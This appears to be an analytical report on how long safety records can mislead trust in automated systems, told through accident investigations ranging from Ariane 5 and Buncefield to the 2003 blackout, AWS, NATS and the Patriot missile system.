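The number became too large about 37 seconds into the sequence. The software detected the error and shut the unit down, as its specification required. The rocket's main computer would normally have switched to the backup, but the backup had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered sideways and broke apart under the force of the air.

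The evidence for this sequence is unusually strong. Searchers recovered both units from the swamp and savanna near the launch site, the memory showed what had happened, and a simulation using the real flight path reproduced it. The board is less certain why people had kept the unnecessary function, but says they "presumably" thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

That view would have been reasonable, since any change can introduce a new fault, but unchanged software can still receive different inputs. Ariane 4 had never produced a number that large, so further successful launches, however many, would not have tested the conversion with one.

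A shutdown of both units on Ariane 4 would have been hard to miss, so the record is unlikely to have left out such failures. The safeguard was also still in place, but it was meant for random hardware faults, not for an error in software that both units shared. The board criticised the programme's wider assumption that software should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault.

Better testing would probably have prevented the accident even if people had trusted Ariane 4's record completely. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this type of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected partly to limit the processor's load and partly because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small enough. Nobody appears to have checked this assumption against Ariane 5's flight path, which the project partners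 had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

The project originally planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but replaced them with software models in 1992, partly because the units already counted as fully qualified. Lions and the board accepted that the arguments for the change had technical merit, but thought it risky to treat use on Ariane 4 as proof that the units were suitable. The missing test was a more direct cause of the accident than Ariane 4's record, which seems to have mattered mainly because it made the test look less necessary.

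### The fuel gauge at Buncefield

Trust in a good record explains much less of the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into a six-million-litre tank. The gauge stuck at 3:05 in the morning, but the petrol kept rising and began to overflow about two and a half hours later. More than 250,000 litres escaped and formed a cloud, which exploded shortly after six. Over 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) put the damage at more than $1.6 billion.

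The tank had three alarms for a high fuel level, but all three used the reading from the stuck gauge, so none of them went off. A separate switch was supposed to close the valves if the level went higher still, but it did not work either.

The official account, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, explains why. The switch had a test lever. Raising it set off the alarm circuit, as a dangerously full tank would. After a test, the tester had to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there, because the switch was disabled if the lever dropped any lower. The manufacturer had not made the padlock's purpose clear, and the contractor's staff apparently thought it was meant to prevent tampering, so they did not fit it.

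A tester could therefore raise the lever, hear the alarm and leave the switch unable to work. Any number of successful tests would show only that the switch worked while someone held the lever up. This fails the second condition, because the test did not reproduce the state in which the switch had to operate.

The gauge had a poor record. It had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and at other times called the contractor, who never found the cause. The supervisors did not enter these failures in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

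Even a working switch would have been weak protection against the sticking gauge. If the switch failed on one demand in 100 and the gauge stuck 50 times a year, always while the tank was filling and without anyone noticing, the depot could expect an overflow about once every two years. In practice supervisors noticed many of the faults, so the tank's overall record was better than its equipment alone would have produced.

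The supervisors knew they had a problem, and one asked for a second high-level switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. They brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind them when tanks were nearly full. But they usually relied on the level alarms to control filling, and sometimes let a tank fill past them when storage space was short. Their single screen could properly show only one tank at a time, and on the night of the explosion the display for this tank was at or near the back of a stack of four others.

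Comparing the amount of fuel entering the tank with the gauge reading might have revealed the problem. The Competent Authority wrote that later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when the two didn't match. An account published by the European Union's Joint Research Centre says the installed system already had this function and suggests that nobody had set it up correctly for this tank. Either way, the gauge showed a constant level for two and a half hours while the tank was filling, and no alarm drew attention to it.

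The COMAH Competent Authority emphasised managerial causes. The amount of fuel passing through the depot had increased fourfold since the late 1960s. Supervisors worked twelve-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours in a week, and had little control over two of the three pipelines. The company responsible for the site had no employees of its own, and its board met twice a year. Auditors checked whether safety systems existed but not whether people used them or whether they worked. Managers' unjustified confidence in the site seems to have come more from paperwork than from a careful reading of past performance. If they had looked at the gauge's record, they would have had good reason to stop relying on it.

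Most of this became public only after the criminal cases against five companies ended in July 2010. Until then, investigators could not publish all they knew about the underlying causes, so other operators had to learn from an incomplete account for several years.

### A new function in the Boeing 737

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that had been in service since 1968. Two of them crashed less than five months apart. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the first crash, off Indonesia in October 2018, killed all 189 people on board. The second was in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both crashes, the pilots struggled against MCAS, a function that could automatically push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

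Boeing designed MCAS partly to keep the 737 MAX similar to earlier 737s. Code7700's *Case Study Lion Air 610* describes it as making the MAX behave like those aircraft as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. During development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail surface further than the company had assumed in its first safety analysis.

The 737's long record could not show whether MCAS was safe, because earlier versions did not have it. Even flights by the MAX were weak evidence, because MCAS was dangerous when the sensor gave a false reading. The relevant exposure was therefore the number of flights on which that happened.

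AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that MCAS's reliance on a single sensor made it vulnerable to false readings. The remaining safeguard was the crew, and Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, and MCAS kept activating. The investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response were wrong, and that the danger did not fit its official classification of "Major", which is less severe than "Hazardous" or "Catastrophic".

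Pilots were poorly prepared to provide the protection that Boeing expected of them. According to The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash*, neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned MCAS. Experience with earlier 737s could not have taught pilots about it either. So although the MAX had a crew, as its predecessors did, the crew was not an equivalent safeguard against this failure.

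How much the 737's reputation contributed is harder to say. The US regulator approved the MAX as a change to an existing design, a process in which reviewers concentrate on what is new and rely on earlier approval for much of the rest. That is sensible if they identify every important change and examine its effects. As these accounts describe them, the Indonesian investigators' findings concern how MCAS was examined and do not show that anyone approved it because older 737s had flown safely. Design assumptions and missing information therefore explain the crash more directly than trust in the 737's record.

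The investigators listed nine contributing factors, and Boeing was not responsible for all of them. AVweb's *Lion Air* includes the crew's performance and maintenance failures among the causes. The Lion Air aircraft's sensor was miscalibrated, and the airline's maintenance staff did not catch it. The crew on the previous flight also had trouble controlling the aircraft but landed safely, and it went back into service with the same sensor.

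## Accident reports on infrastructure: power, rail, shipping, air traffic and cloud computing

People who run power grids, ships and railways have sometimes worked for hours without any clear sign that their equipment had stopped doing its job, which is called a *silent failure*. The pilots of the Lion Air aircraft, by contrast, knew that something was wrong, but not what. Silent failures can make a track record misleading, because a broken alarm looks the same from a control room as a day without problems, and both may be logged as successes.

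### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

FirstEnergy supplied electricity to much of northern Ohio. Its operators could not watch every measurement at once, so they relied on a computer system, GE's XA/21, to sound an alarm when a power line switched off or a reading went outside its limits. On 14 August 2003 the alarms stopped, and it took the control room almost an hour and a half to react. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the times:

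| Time | On the grid | At FirstEnergy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13:31 | A generating unit near Cleveland shuts down | Operators ask other power stations to help hold up the voltage |
| 14:14 | | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, switches off and reconnects | No alarm; AEP, a neighbouring utility, phones about it at 14:32 |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | | The server running the alarms fails, then its backup; automatic messages alert the computer staff |
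| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line hits a tree and switches off | No alarm |
| 15:08 | | Computer staff restart the main server and think they have fixed it |
| 15:19 | | AEP phones again; an operator replies that he has had no alarms and sees no problem |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line hits a tree and switches off | No alarm |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line switches off for good | A minute later, an operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
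| 15:45 | Smaller lines are failing around Akron | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:06 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line switches off | It is too late to stop the failures from spreading |

Within minutes, lines and power stations shut down across eight American states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (Minkel, 2008) reports that the blackout contributed to at least 11 deaths and cost an estimated $6 billion.

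The software fault was a *race condition*, an error that appears only when two parts of a program act at the wrong moment relative to each other. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*, two processes wrote to the same data at once, which corrupted it and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds. GE's team needed about eight weeks to find the mistake and had to slow the system down to reproduce it.

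New events piled up behind the stuck program until the server failed. The backup server took over as planned, but it received the alarm program in its stuck state and failed 13 minutes later. When the computer staff restarted the main server, its diagnostic checks showed every process running. The alarm program was still stuck, and nobody asked the operators whether alarms were arriving.

The rest of the system kept collecting accurate measurements and sending them to neighbouring organisations. An operator who knew the alarms had failed could have searched the screens by hand. There were plenty of clues, including phone calls from AEP and a nuclear plant, and wall charts whose pens had begun to draw flat lines. But operators dismissed the calls because they saw no alarms. Soon after the 15:19 call, AEP's staff dismissed their own equipment's accurate reading as a "fluke", so the missing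 alarms in one control room may have helped to discredit good evidence in another.

A long silence can be evidence that an alarm system has failed. Suppose alarms normally arrive at random, about once every ten minutes, and the chance that the system has just failed is 1 in 4,000. A working system would stay silent for an hour with probability e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. After a silent hour, the chance that the system has failed is about 1 in 11, and after ninety minutes it is about two in three. These figures are invented, but the operators knew that voltages were sagging on a hot afternoon, so they had some reason to expect alarms.

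Operators shouldn't have to do this sum in their heads. An alarm system can send a regular signal to a separate device that sounds its own alarm when the signal stops. The Task Force notes that FirstEnergy's system could not alert operators to its own failure.

### What the three million hours covered

GE's Mike Unum told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without anything triggering the fault, and that he wasn't sure more testing would have revealed it. That record is still consistent with about one failure per million hours, and it covers only this fault. FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the alarm program had failed before, though not in the same way, and one said it was not unusual for alarms to fail. An operator deciding how far to trust a screen that showed no alarms needed to know how often the alarms failed for any reason, and that rate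 was evidently higher.

Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, rejected the suggestion that such faults are in the nature of software. He blamed the makers of critical systems for neglecting a large body of research on building them robustly. Unum may be right that no reasonable amount of testing would have found this mistake. If so, that is more reason to design control rooms on the assumption that alarms will sometimes fail. FirstEnergy's control room lacked the wall map of lines and power stations that many others had, which might have shown the operators what they were missing.

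The power lines had reassuring records too. A FirstEnergy executive told investigators that Harding–Chamberlin, Star–South Canton and Sammis–Star had gone two and a half years without a sustained outage. But a summer without contact showed only that the trees were short enough that summer, and they kept growing. Harding–Chamberlin was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it failed, so the line had not sagged unusually low. FirstEnergy inspected its lines from the air twice a year, and its notes from spring 2003 listed fewer problems than those from the two previous years. The Task Force took this as a sign that people can't judge the distance between a tree and a line from an aircraft.

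The Task Force sorted the causes into four groups. Three were poor tree-cutting, the operators' poor grasp of what was happening, and the failure of FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council to understand how vulnerable the Cleveland area was to a voltage collapse. The fourth concerned outside organisations that should have helped, such as MISO, the regional coordinator. MISO had a program that estimated the state of the grid every five minutes. At midday an analyst switched off the automatic runs to fix a problem, forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. Further data problems kept MISO from using the program properly until two minutes before the cascade.

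Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have averted it. FirstEnergy had no automatic way to do this, and its operators had never trained for emergencies on a simulator. Alarms would have given them time, but they would still have had to decide, without practice, to black out many of their own customers.

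### A ship seventeen miles from its plotted position

Unlike FirstEnergy's operators, who had callers contradicting their screens, the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had to look for contradictory evidence themselves. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board and ran aground the next evening near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

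Within about an hour of departure, the antenna cable of the ship's satellite receiver had come loose. The receiver gave a brief chirp, showed the letters "DR" in small type, and switched to *dead reckoning*, estimating the ship's position from its last known position and its speed and heading since. The autopilot took its positions from this receiver, and the autopilot's designers had not planned for a receiver that kept sending positions after losing the satellite signal. For more than thirty hours, the autopilot kept the estimated position on the planned route while wind and current pushed the ship off it by an average of about half a mile an hour.

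The autopilot was designed to sound an alarm if the receiver's position disagreed with the autopilot's own dead-reckoned estimate. Both estimates now depended on the same compass and speed measurements, so they agreed and the alarm stayed off. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took the positions from the same receiver. A separate radio navigation set was working on board, and a single comparison with it would have exposed the error.

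As the ship neared land, the officers interpreted what they saw to fit the display. One of them mistook a buoy on the radar for the one he was expecting, which marked a different place. Another told the captain that he had seen the next buoy when he had not.

This is a clearer case of misplaced trust in automation than the blackout. In its *Safety Recommendation* to the cruise line, the NTSB listed the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system first among the causes, followed by the company's failure to prepare them properly. The ship had been in service since 1992, so the officers had about three years of experience with satellite positions that were normally right. That experience was good evidence of how the receiver worked with a signal, but hardly any evidence of what the autopilot would do during a long loss of signal, which the officers had probably never been through.

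The officers should have compared the two position readings more often as the ship approached the shoals, because an undetected error was becoming much more dangerous and the comparison takes perhaps a minute. Moray and Inagaki's point that people should look less often at reliable equipment could justify infrequent comparisons only in the open ocean.

### The train that the track circuit missed

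On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train under automatic control ran into the back of another near Fort Totten station. The NTSB reports that nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and that emergency crews took 52 to hospital.

Metro used track circuits to locate its trains. In each circuit, a transmitter sends an electrical signal through a stretch of rail to a receiver. A train on that stretch short-circuits the signal because its wheels and axles connect the two rails. When the receiver gets no signal, the control system treats the stretch as occupied. The design is meant to fail safely. If a wire breaks or the power goes off, the signal also disappears, so the worst result should be a train that stops unnecessarily.

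At Fort Totten the circuit failed the other way, registering an occupied track as empty. METRO Magazine (2009) reported that investigators had found a transmitter producing a spurious signal, which bypassed the rails and was similar enough to the valid signal to be mistaken for it. According to a letter by the NTSB (2010), the control system should have kept the following train at a safe distance. Instead, the system stopped detecting the train in front, which received no speed commands and came to a stop, and kept commanding the train behind to run at speed. The second train's operator applied the emergency brake too late to prevent a collision.

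Workers had replaced part of this circuit five days earlier. After that, the system failed to detect most trains as they crossed it, but they were moving fast enough to roll on to the next circuit, where the system detected them again. Each of these trains added a safe journey to Metro's record even though the equipment that kept trains apart had failed. Investigators concluded that the work crews would have discovered the fault if they had followed Metro's test procedure on the day of the replacement or the day after.

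Metro had also had a warning in 2005, when circuits near Rosslyn station failed to detect trains and operators avoided collisions by braking. Metro then developed a better test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission case study *June 2009 Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2011) repeats the investigators' finding that Metro never used the test across the whole system, and that the test would have identified the Fort Totten fault before the accident. Metro knew of the danger and could detect it but did not make the test routine, so a clean record explains little about this accident.

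### Going back to automatic driving

After the collision, Metro put its trains under manual control. Operators drove them until December 2024, except during a period of automatic driving on the Red Line that began in 2015. Automatic driving returned to that line in December 2024 and to the other lines in 2025.

The years of manual driving were not evidence that automatic driving had become safe, because a person was controlling every train. Manual control also did not repair the track circuits, although it may have made an operator more likely to notice a train ahead in time. Evidence about the circuits was more relevant. The NTSB had recommended that Metro permanently remove the type of module that failed at Fort Totten, and Metro replaced those modules over the following years. Metro also tested automatic driving before restoring it, and its regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission,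 reviewed the plan. In public, Metro emphasised smoother, faster journeys and fewer operator mistakes.

Those are benefits of automatic driving, but they are weak evidence that a circuit won't fail to detect a train again. Replacing the modules is better evidence than a long period without a collision because it removes a known cause, though it can't rule out some other unsafe failure. A continuous check by computer can also help. If the system stops detecting a train on one stretch of track and next detects it two stretches further on, the train has crossed a faulty circuit, and the computer can report this before a train stops there.

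### One flight plan and two identical programs

On 28 August 2023, a British air traffic control program that processed flight plans shut itself down, and its backup did the same. All automatic processing stopped within about 20 seconds of one plan's arrival. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) says the incident affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and puts the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

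The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Airlines describe a route as a list of named points, and a European system had added points to this list before passing it to NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK. NATS's program then had to find where the aircraft would leave British airspace. It accepted only points that were also in the airline's original list, so it rejected the first two candidates, which the European system had added. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original list also contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

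The program calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace long before entering it. It treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep false information from reaching the controllers. The backup then processed the same plan in the same way and also shut down, much as the second guidance unit had on Ariane 5.

The airline had done nothing wrong. More than 3,000 points around the world share a code with another point, and the flight had operated before on nominally the same route. But the exact route changes from day to day, and the failure needed several details to coincide:

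- The route had to include two points with the same code, one before British airspace and one after it.
- The second had to be close to where the aircraft left British airspace.
- The airline's list had to contain the first point but not the second, which the European system then had to add.
- The true exit point had to be missing from the airline's list.

NATS said that the program had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without meeting this problem. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still have been as high as one per 5 million plans, or about one failure every twenty months at that volume. Whether that was acceptable depended on what would happen when the program stopped.

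The fallback was for staff to type in the flight plans by hand. In normal operation, they corrected the few plans that the program rejected, and NATS had enough terminals and trained staff for that. On the day of the failure, the main centre had seven terminals. The automatic system handled about 800 plans an hour in a busy period, while manual entry could handle about 60. Each hour at the busy rate would add about 740 plans to the backlog, more than twelve hours' work at the manual rate. A more reliable program left less manual work to keep a larger team in practice. The review does not attribute the small number of staff to the program's good record, but a fallback designed for everyday corrections was bound to be far too small for a complete stoppage.

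The review considers the manual fallback satisfactory for safety. NATS restricted flights to the number controllers could manage, and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. The restrictions also stranded passengers. Shutting down was a safe response to apparently corrupt data, but it caused a great deal of avoidable disruption if the program could have set aside the one plan for a person to correct and continued with the others. NATS quickly added filters to stop the same combination from reaching the program again.

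Recovery also required people to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. Newswav (2024) reports that staff contacted a more senior engineer 34 minutes after the junior engineer on site began checking the system, and then could not readily verify the senior engineer's login details remotely. A practice exercise might have exposed the login problem, which would not have shown up in a long run of successful flight plans.

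### Amazon's empty address

Two copies of a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, caused a failure by doing different things at the same time, unlike NATS's two programs, which failed because they did the same thing.

The failure began late on the evening of 19 October 2025, Pacific time, in a group of data centres in northern Virginia. It affected DynamoDB, a database service on which many of Amazon's other services depend. Computers find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the internet's address directory, and Amazon had automated the upkeep of hundreds of thousands of these address records. Amazon's published account describes what went wrong:

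1. One program, the Planner, regularly produced new plans for which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently to put the plans into effect.
2. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
3. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
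4. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its earlier check was by now out of date.
5. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted plans much older than its own. One of these was the old plan that had just come back into use.

This left DynamoDB's main address record empty, so programs that looked it up could not find the service. It also left the automation unable to repair itself, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand.

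This was another race condition. As with the alarm software in Ohio, millions of normal runs would have been weak evidence against it, because a normal run finished before its check went out of date. A run tested that part of the design only if it was unusually slow and another Enactor was cleaning up at the wrong moment. Amazon ran three Enactors so that the loss of one would not stop updates, but this also allowed them to interfere with one another.

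The engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but new virtual computers were not working normally again until early the next afternoon, about fourteen hours after the first fault. The system that starts them had lost track of many of the physical machines it managed. When DynamoDB returned, that system had so much work to redo that it could not catch up, and Amazon had no established procedure for recovering from this.

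Amazon's automation was allowed to delete a plan that was in use, and the check that should have protected the current plan ran only once, at the start. Checking again immediately before each change, or refusing to leave an important address empty, could have limited the damage without putting a person in charge of every update. Maintaining hundreds of thousands of changing addresses by hand would have been impractical, and Amazon's account does not show that managers removed a safeguard because the automation had worked well.

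Amazon switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race condition and add protections before turning them back on. That seems reasonable, since every region might share the flaw.

### The American ground stop of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, a communications failure led the US Federal Aviation Administration to stop all departures nationwide for more than four hours. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that by 8 p.m. Eastern Time, more than 10,000 flights had been late and airlines had cancelled 5,000. The failure affected all 22 regional centres that direct aircraft between airports, according to The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026).

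Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that day, without the results of an investigation, that overloaded switches and routers, the devices that pass data around a network, had produced inconsistent data. The FAA had recently begun introducing an AI-enhanced air traffic tool called SMART, and some people suspected that it was involved. Its maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied this. The company has an interest in denying it, but Duffy's explanation didn't involve the tool either.

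On this evidence, the stop shows how heavily American aviation depends on its communications network, but not that anyone had trusted an automated system with a decision it was unfit to make. Officials knew that the data had become unreliable, and it was people who decided to keep aircraft on the ground while those in the air landed. The case would be more relevant to track records if investigators found, for example, that the FAA had given up a separate backup network because the main one had worked well for years.

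## Investigations of military systems: air defence, nuclear warning and targeting

An air defence battery may go ten years without firing at an enemy and then fight for a month. Its operators therefore have much less experience to learn from than those who run air traffic computers, which process millions of flight plans between failures. If the battery stopped 30 missiles out of 30, its operators could conclude from the rule of three only that it probably misses fewer than one in ten.

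Unlike a storm, an enemy also looks for a system's weak points and chooses conditions that exploit them. Suppose an air-defence battery stops every missile except those that fly very low, and 2% of past attacks came in low. Its success rate is 98%. Once the enemy notices the gap, every missile comes in low and the battery stops none. Only two of every 100 past engagements are evidence of how the battery performs against these attacks.

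Combat results are hard to check, because the wreckage may be scattered over a desert or lying on the seabed, and armed forces keep much of what they know secret. Peacetime tests provide only some of the missing evidence. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes government auditors' findings about 1980s tests of Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system. In these tests, threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell that one was due when other aircraft left the range.

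### Counting Scuds in 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The US Army's Patriot air defence system launched 158 interceptors in response, and the public heard that they hardly ever missed. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* reports that the official success rate fell from 100% during the war to 96%, 80%, 70% and then 52%. By then, the Army was highly confident of success against only 25% of the warheads Patriot had targeted.

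GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress, then examined the evidence for those claims. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reports strong evidence, such as Patriot fragments in a Scud, of success in about 9% of engagements. For another 16% the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that the interceptor had come close.

The early figures were so high partly because Patriot's computer recorded a "probable kill" whenever an interceptor exploded near the target's calculated position. The fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the blast was likely to destroy a warhead. At least 45% of the interceptors went after debris or false targets, since the Scuds tended to break up as they fell.

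People on the ground did not correct these errors. Davis (1992) told Congress in *Operation Desert Storm*, his testimony for GAO, that one of the Army's two main sources assumed Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found damage, although some units had never looked. One engineer surveyed the Saudi sites in 24 days, often after people had filled in the craters. In several cases, operators reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

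Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, made a reasonable argument in Patriot's defence. He said that a Scud warhead would demolish most houses, and that dozens of Scuds had fallen in populated areas without catastrophic damage, so something must have stopped them. But the committee found that some Scuds which no Patriot had engaged also broke up and landed as duds, and the Army would have counted any of these as a success if a Patriot had fired at it.

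Theodore Postol of MIT studied television footage of about 25 attempted interceptions and concluded that nearly all had missed by hundreds of metres. The physicist Peter Zimmerman answered that video is too slow to show an interception properly, since a Scud travels about 35 metres between frames. That is a good reason to distrust a measured miss of 50 metres, but it doesn't easily explain one of 300. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) was still reviewing the arguments eight years after the war.

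The true success rate may have been higher than 9%, because that figure counts only the cases with strong evidence of success. GAO concluded that the data needed to settle the question did not exist. Anyone deciding how far to rely on Patriot could not have known whether it stopped a quarter of the warheads or almost none.

### A hundred hours at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains why the Patriot battery protecting the area never fired at it.

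When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile should appear next and ignores everything outside that area. The prediction depends on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second and then converted into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second on every tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error was about a third of a second, and a Scud travels roughly 2,000 metres per second.

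| Hours since the last restart | Clock error in seconds | Error in where the radar looked, in metres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the target fell outside the area the radar was searching. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

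The Army had designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid detection. Over eight hours, the system's clock lost less time than an aircraft at twice the speed of sound takes to travel 20 metres, so Patriot could have been used in its original role for years without anyone noticing the fault. In the Gulf, the targets were much faster and the batteries stayed in one place. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

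The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the radar's search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Patriot loses its target when the shift reaches 50%, and the shift grows in proportion to time, so the limit was 20 hours. Officials assumed that American crews did not run their systems for that long, so nobody did this calculation. They corrected the software, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the corrected software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. GAO says it reached Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack.

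The data came from Israel because Israeli commanders had attached recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had recorders but did not use them, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down. This was a sensible worry during a war, but it meant American crews could run the system for days without learning anything about its accuracy.

### Automatic firing in 2003

The Patriot air defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the US Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

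The rules for automatic firing came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many aircraft and the radar picture is often ambiguous. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when Patriot entered service its operators had instructions not to use that mode. Hawley writes that after the Gulf War the Army congratulated itself, grew complacent and came to trust the automatic mode more than it should have. It also cut operators' training and put less experienced people in the crews. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the danger, but he says his arguments had no effect.

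The Patriot case shows more clearly than most accidents in this report's other fields how a handover can rest partly on a track record, and here the record was badly miscounted. Even so, the Army would have needed some automation whatever had happened in 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception. Hawley's account may also make the choice look simpler than it was, since he is describing a dispute in which events proved him right. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, independently found that Patriot's operation in the 2003 Iraq war was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

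On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause and that the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that this equipment appeared to the Tornado's crew to be working normally.

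Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch. They put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Just over a week later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. Ding explains that this could happen when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. Hawley says the officer either did not know or did not remember that readying a launcher would make it fire.

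The new safeguard let a person control the launchers but not the decision to fire, and nobody seems to have tested it under pressure. According to a 2004 newspaper article copied in the AI Incident Database, the military took more than 20 months to release its investigation, so other users of Patriot had to wait for the details.

Apart from the two accidents, Patriot was successful. It engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Board counted eight clear successes and one probable one. These missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up, so they were probably easier targets. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* notes that Iraq fired no Scuds.

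Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the Board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations and two led to a shoot-down, Patriot and its crews treated friendly aircraft correctly 99.9999% of the time. Yet by Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft. There were so few enemy missiles that even a tiny error rate made friendly aircraft a large share of the 'targets' Patriot engaged.

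Friendly aircraft's identification signals had already failed in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had ever properly fixed the problem. There were also stories of close calls from 1991. Ding mostly blames the way the Army bought its software, since soldiers could try out a system only when it was nearly finished and too expensive to redesign. His account is compatible with Hawley's, because a crew can't easily compensate for a confusing system, especially one it has learned not to question. Hawley adds that the rule requiring "positive human control" of such weapons has never been clearly defined, and that in practice people treat a "warm body" at the controls as enough.

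### A crew that misread accurate data

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter. About four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

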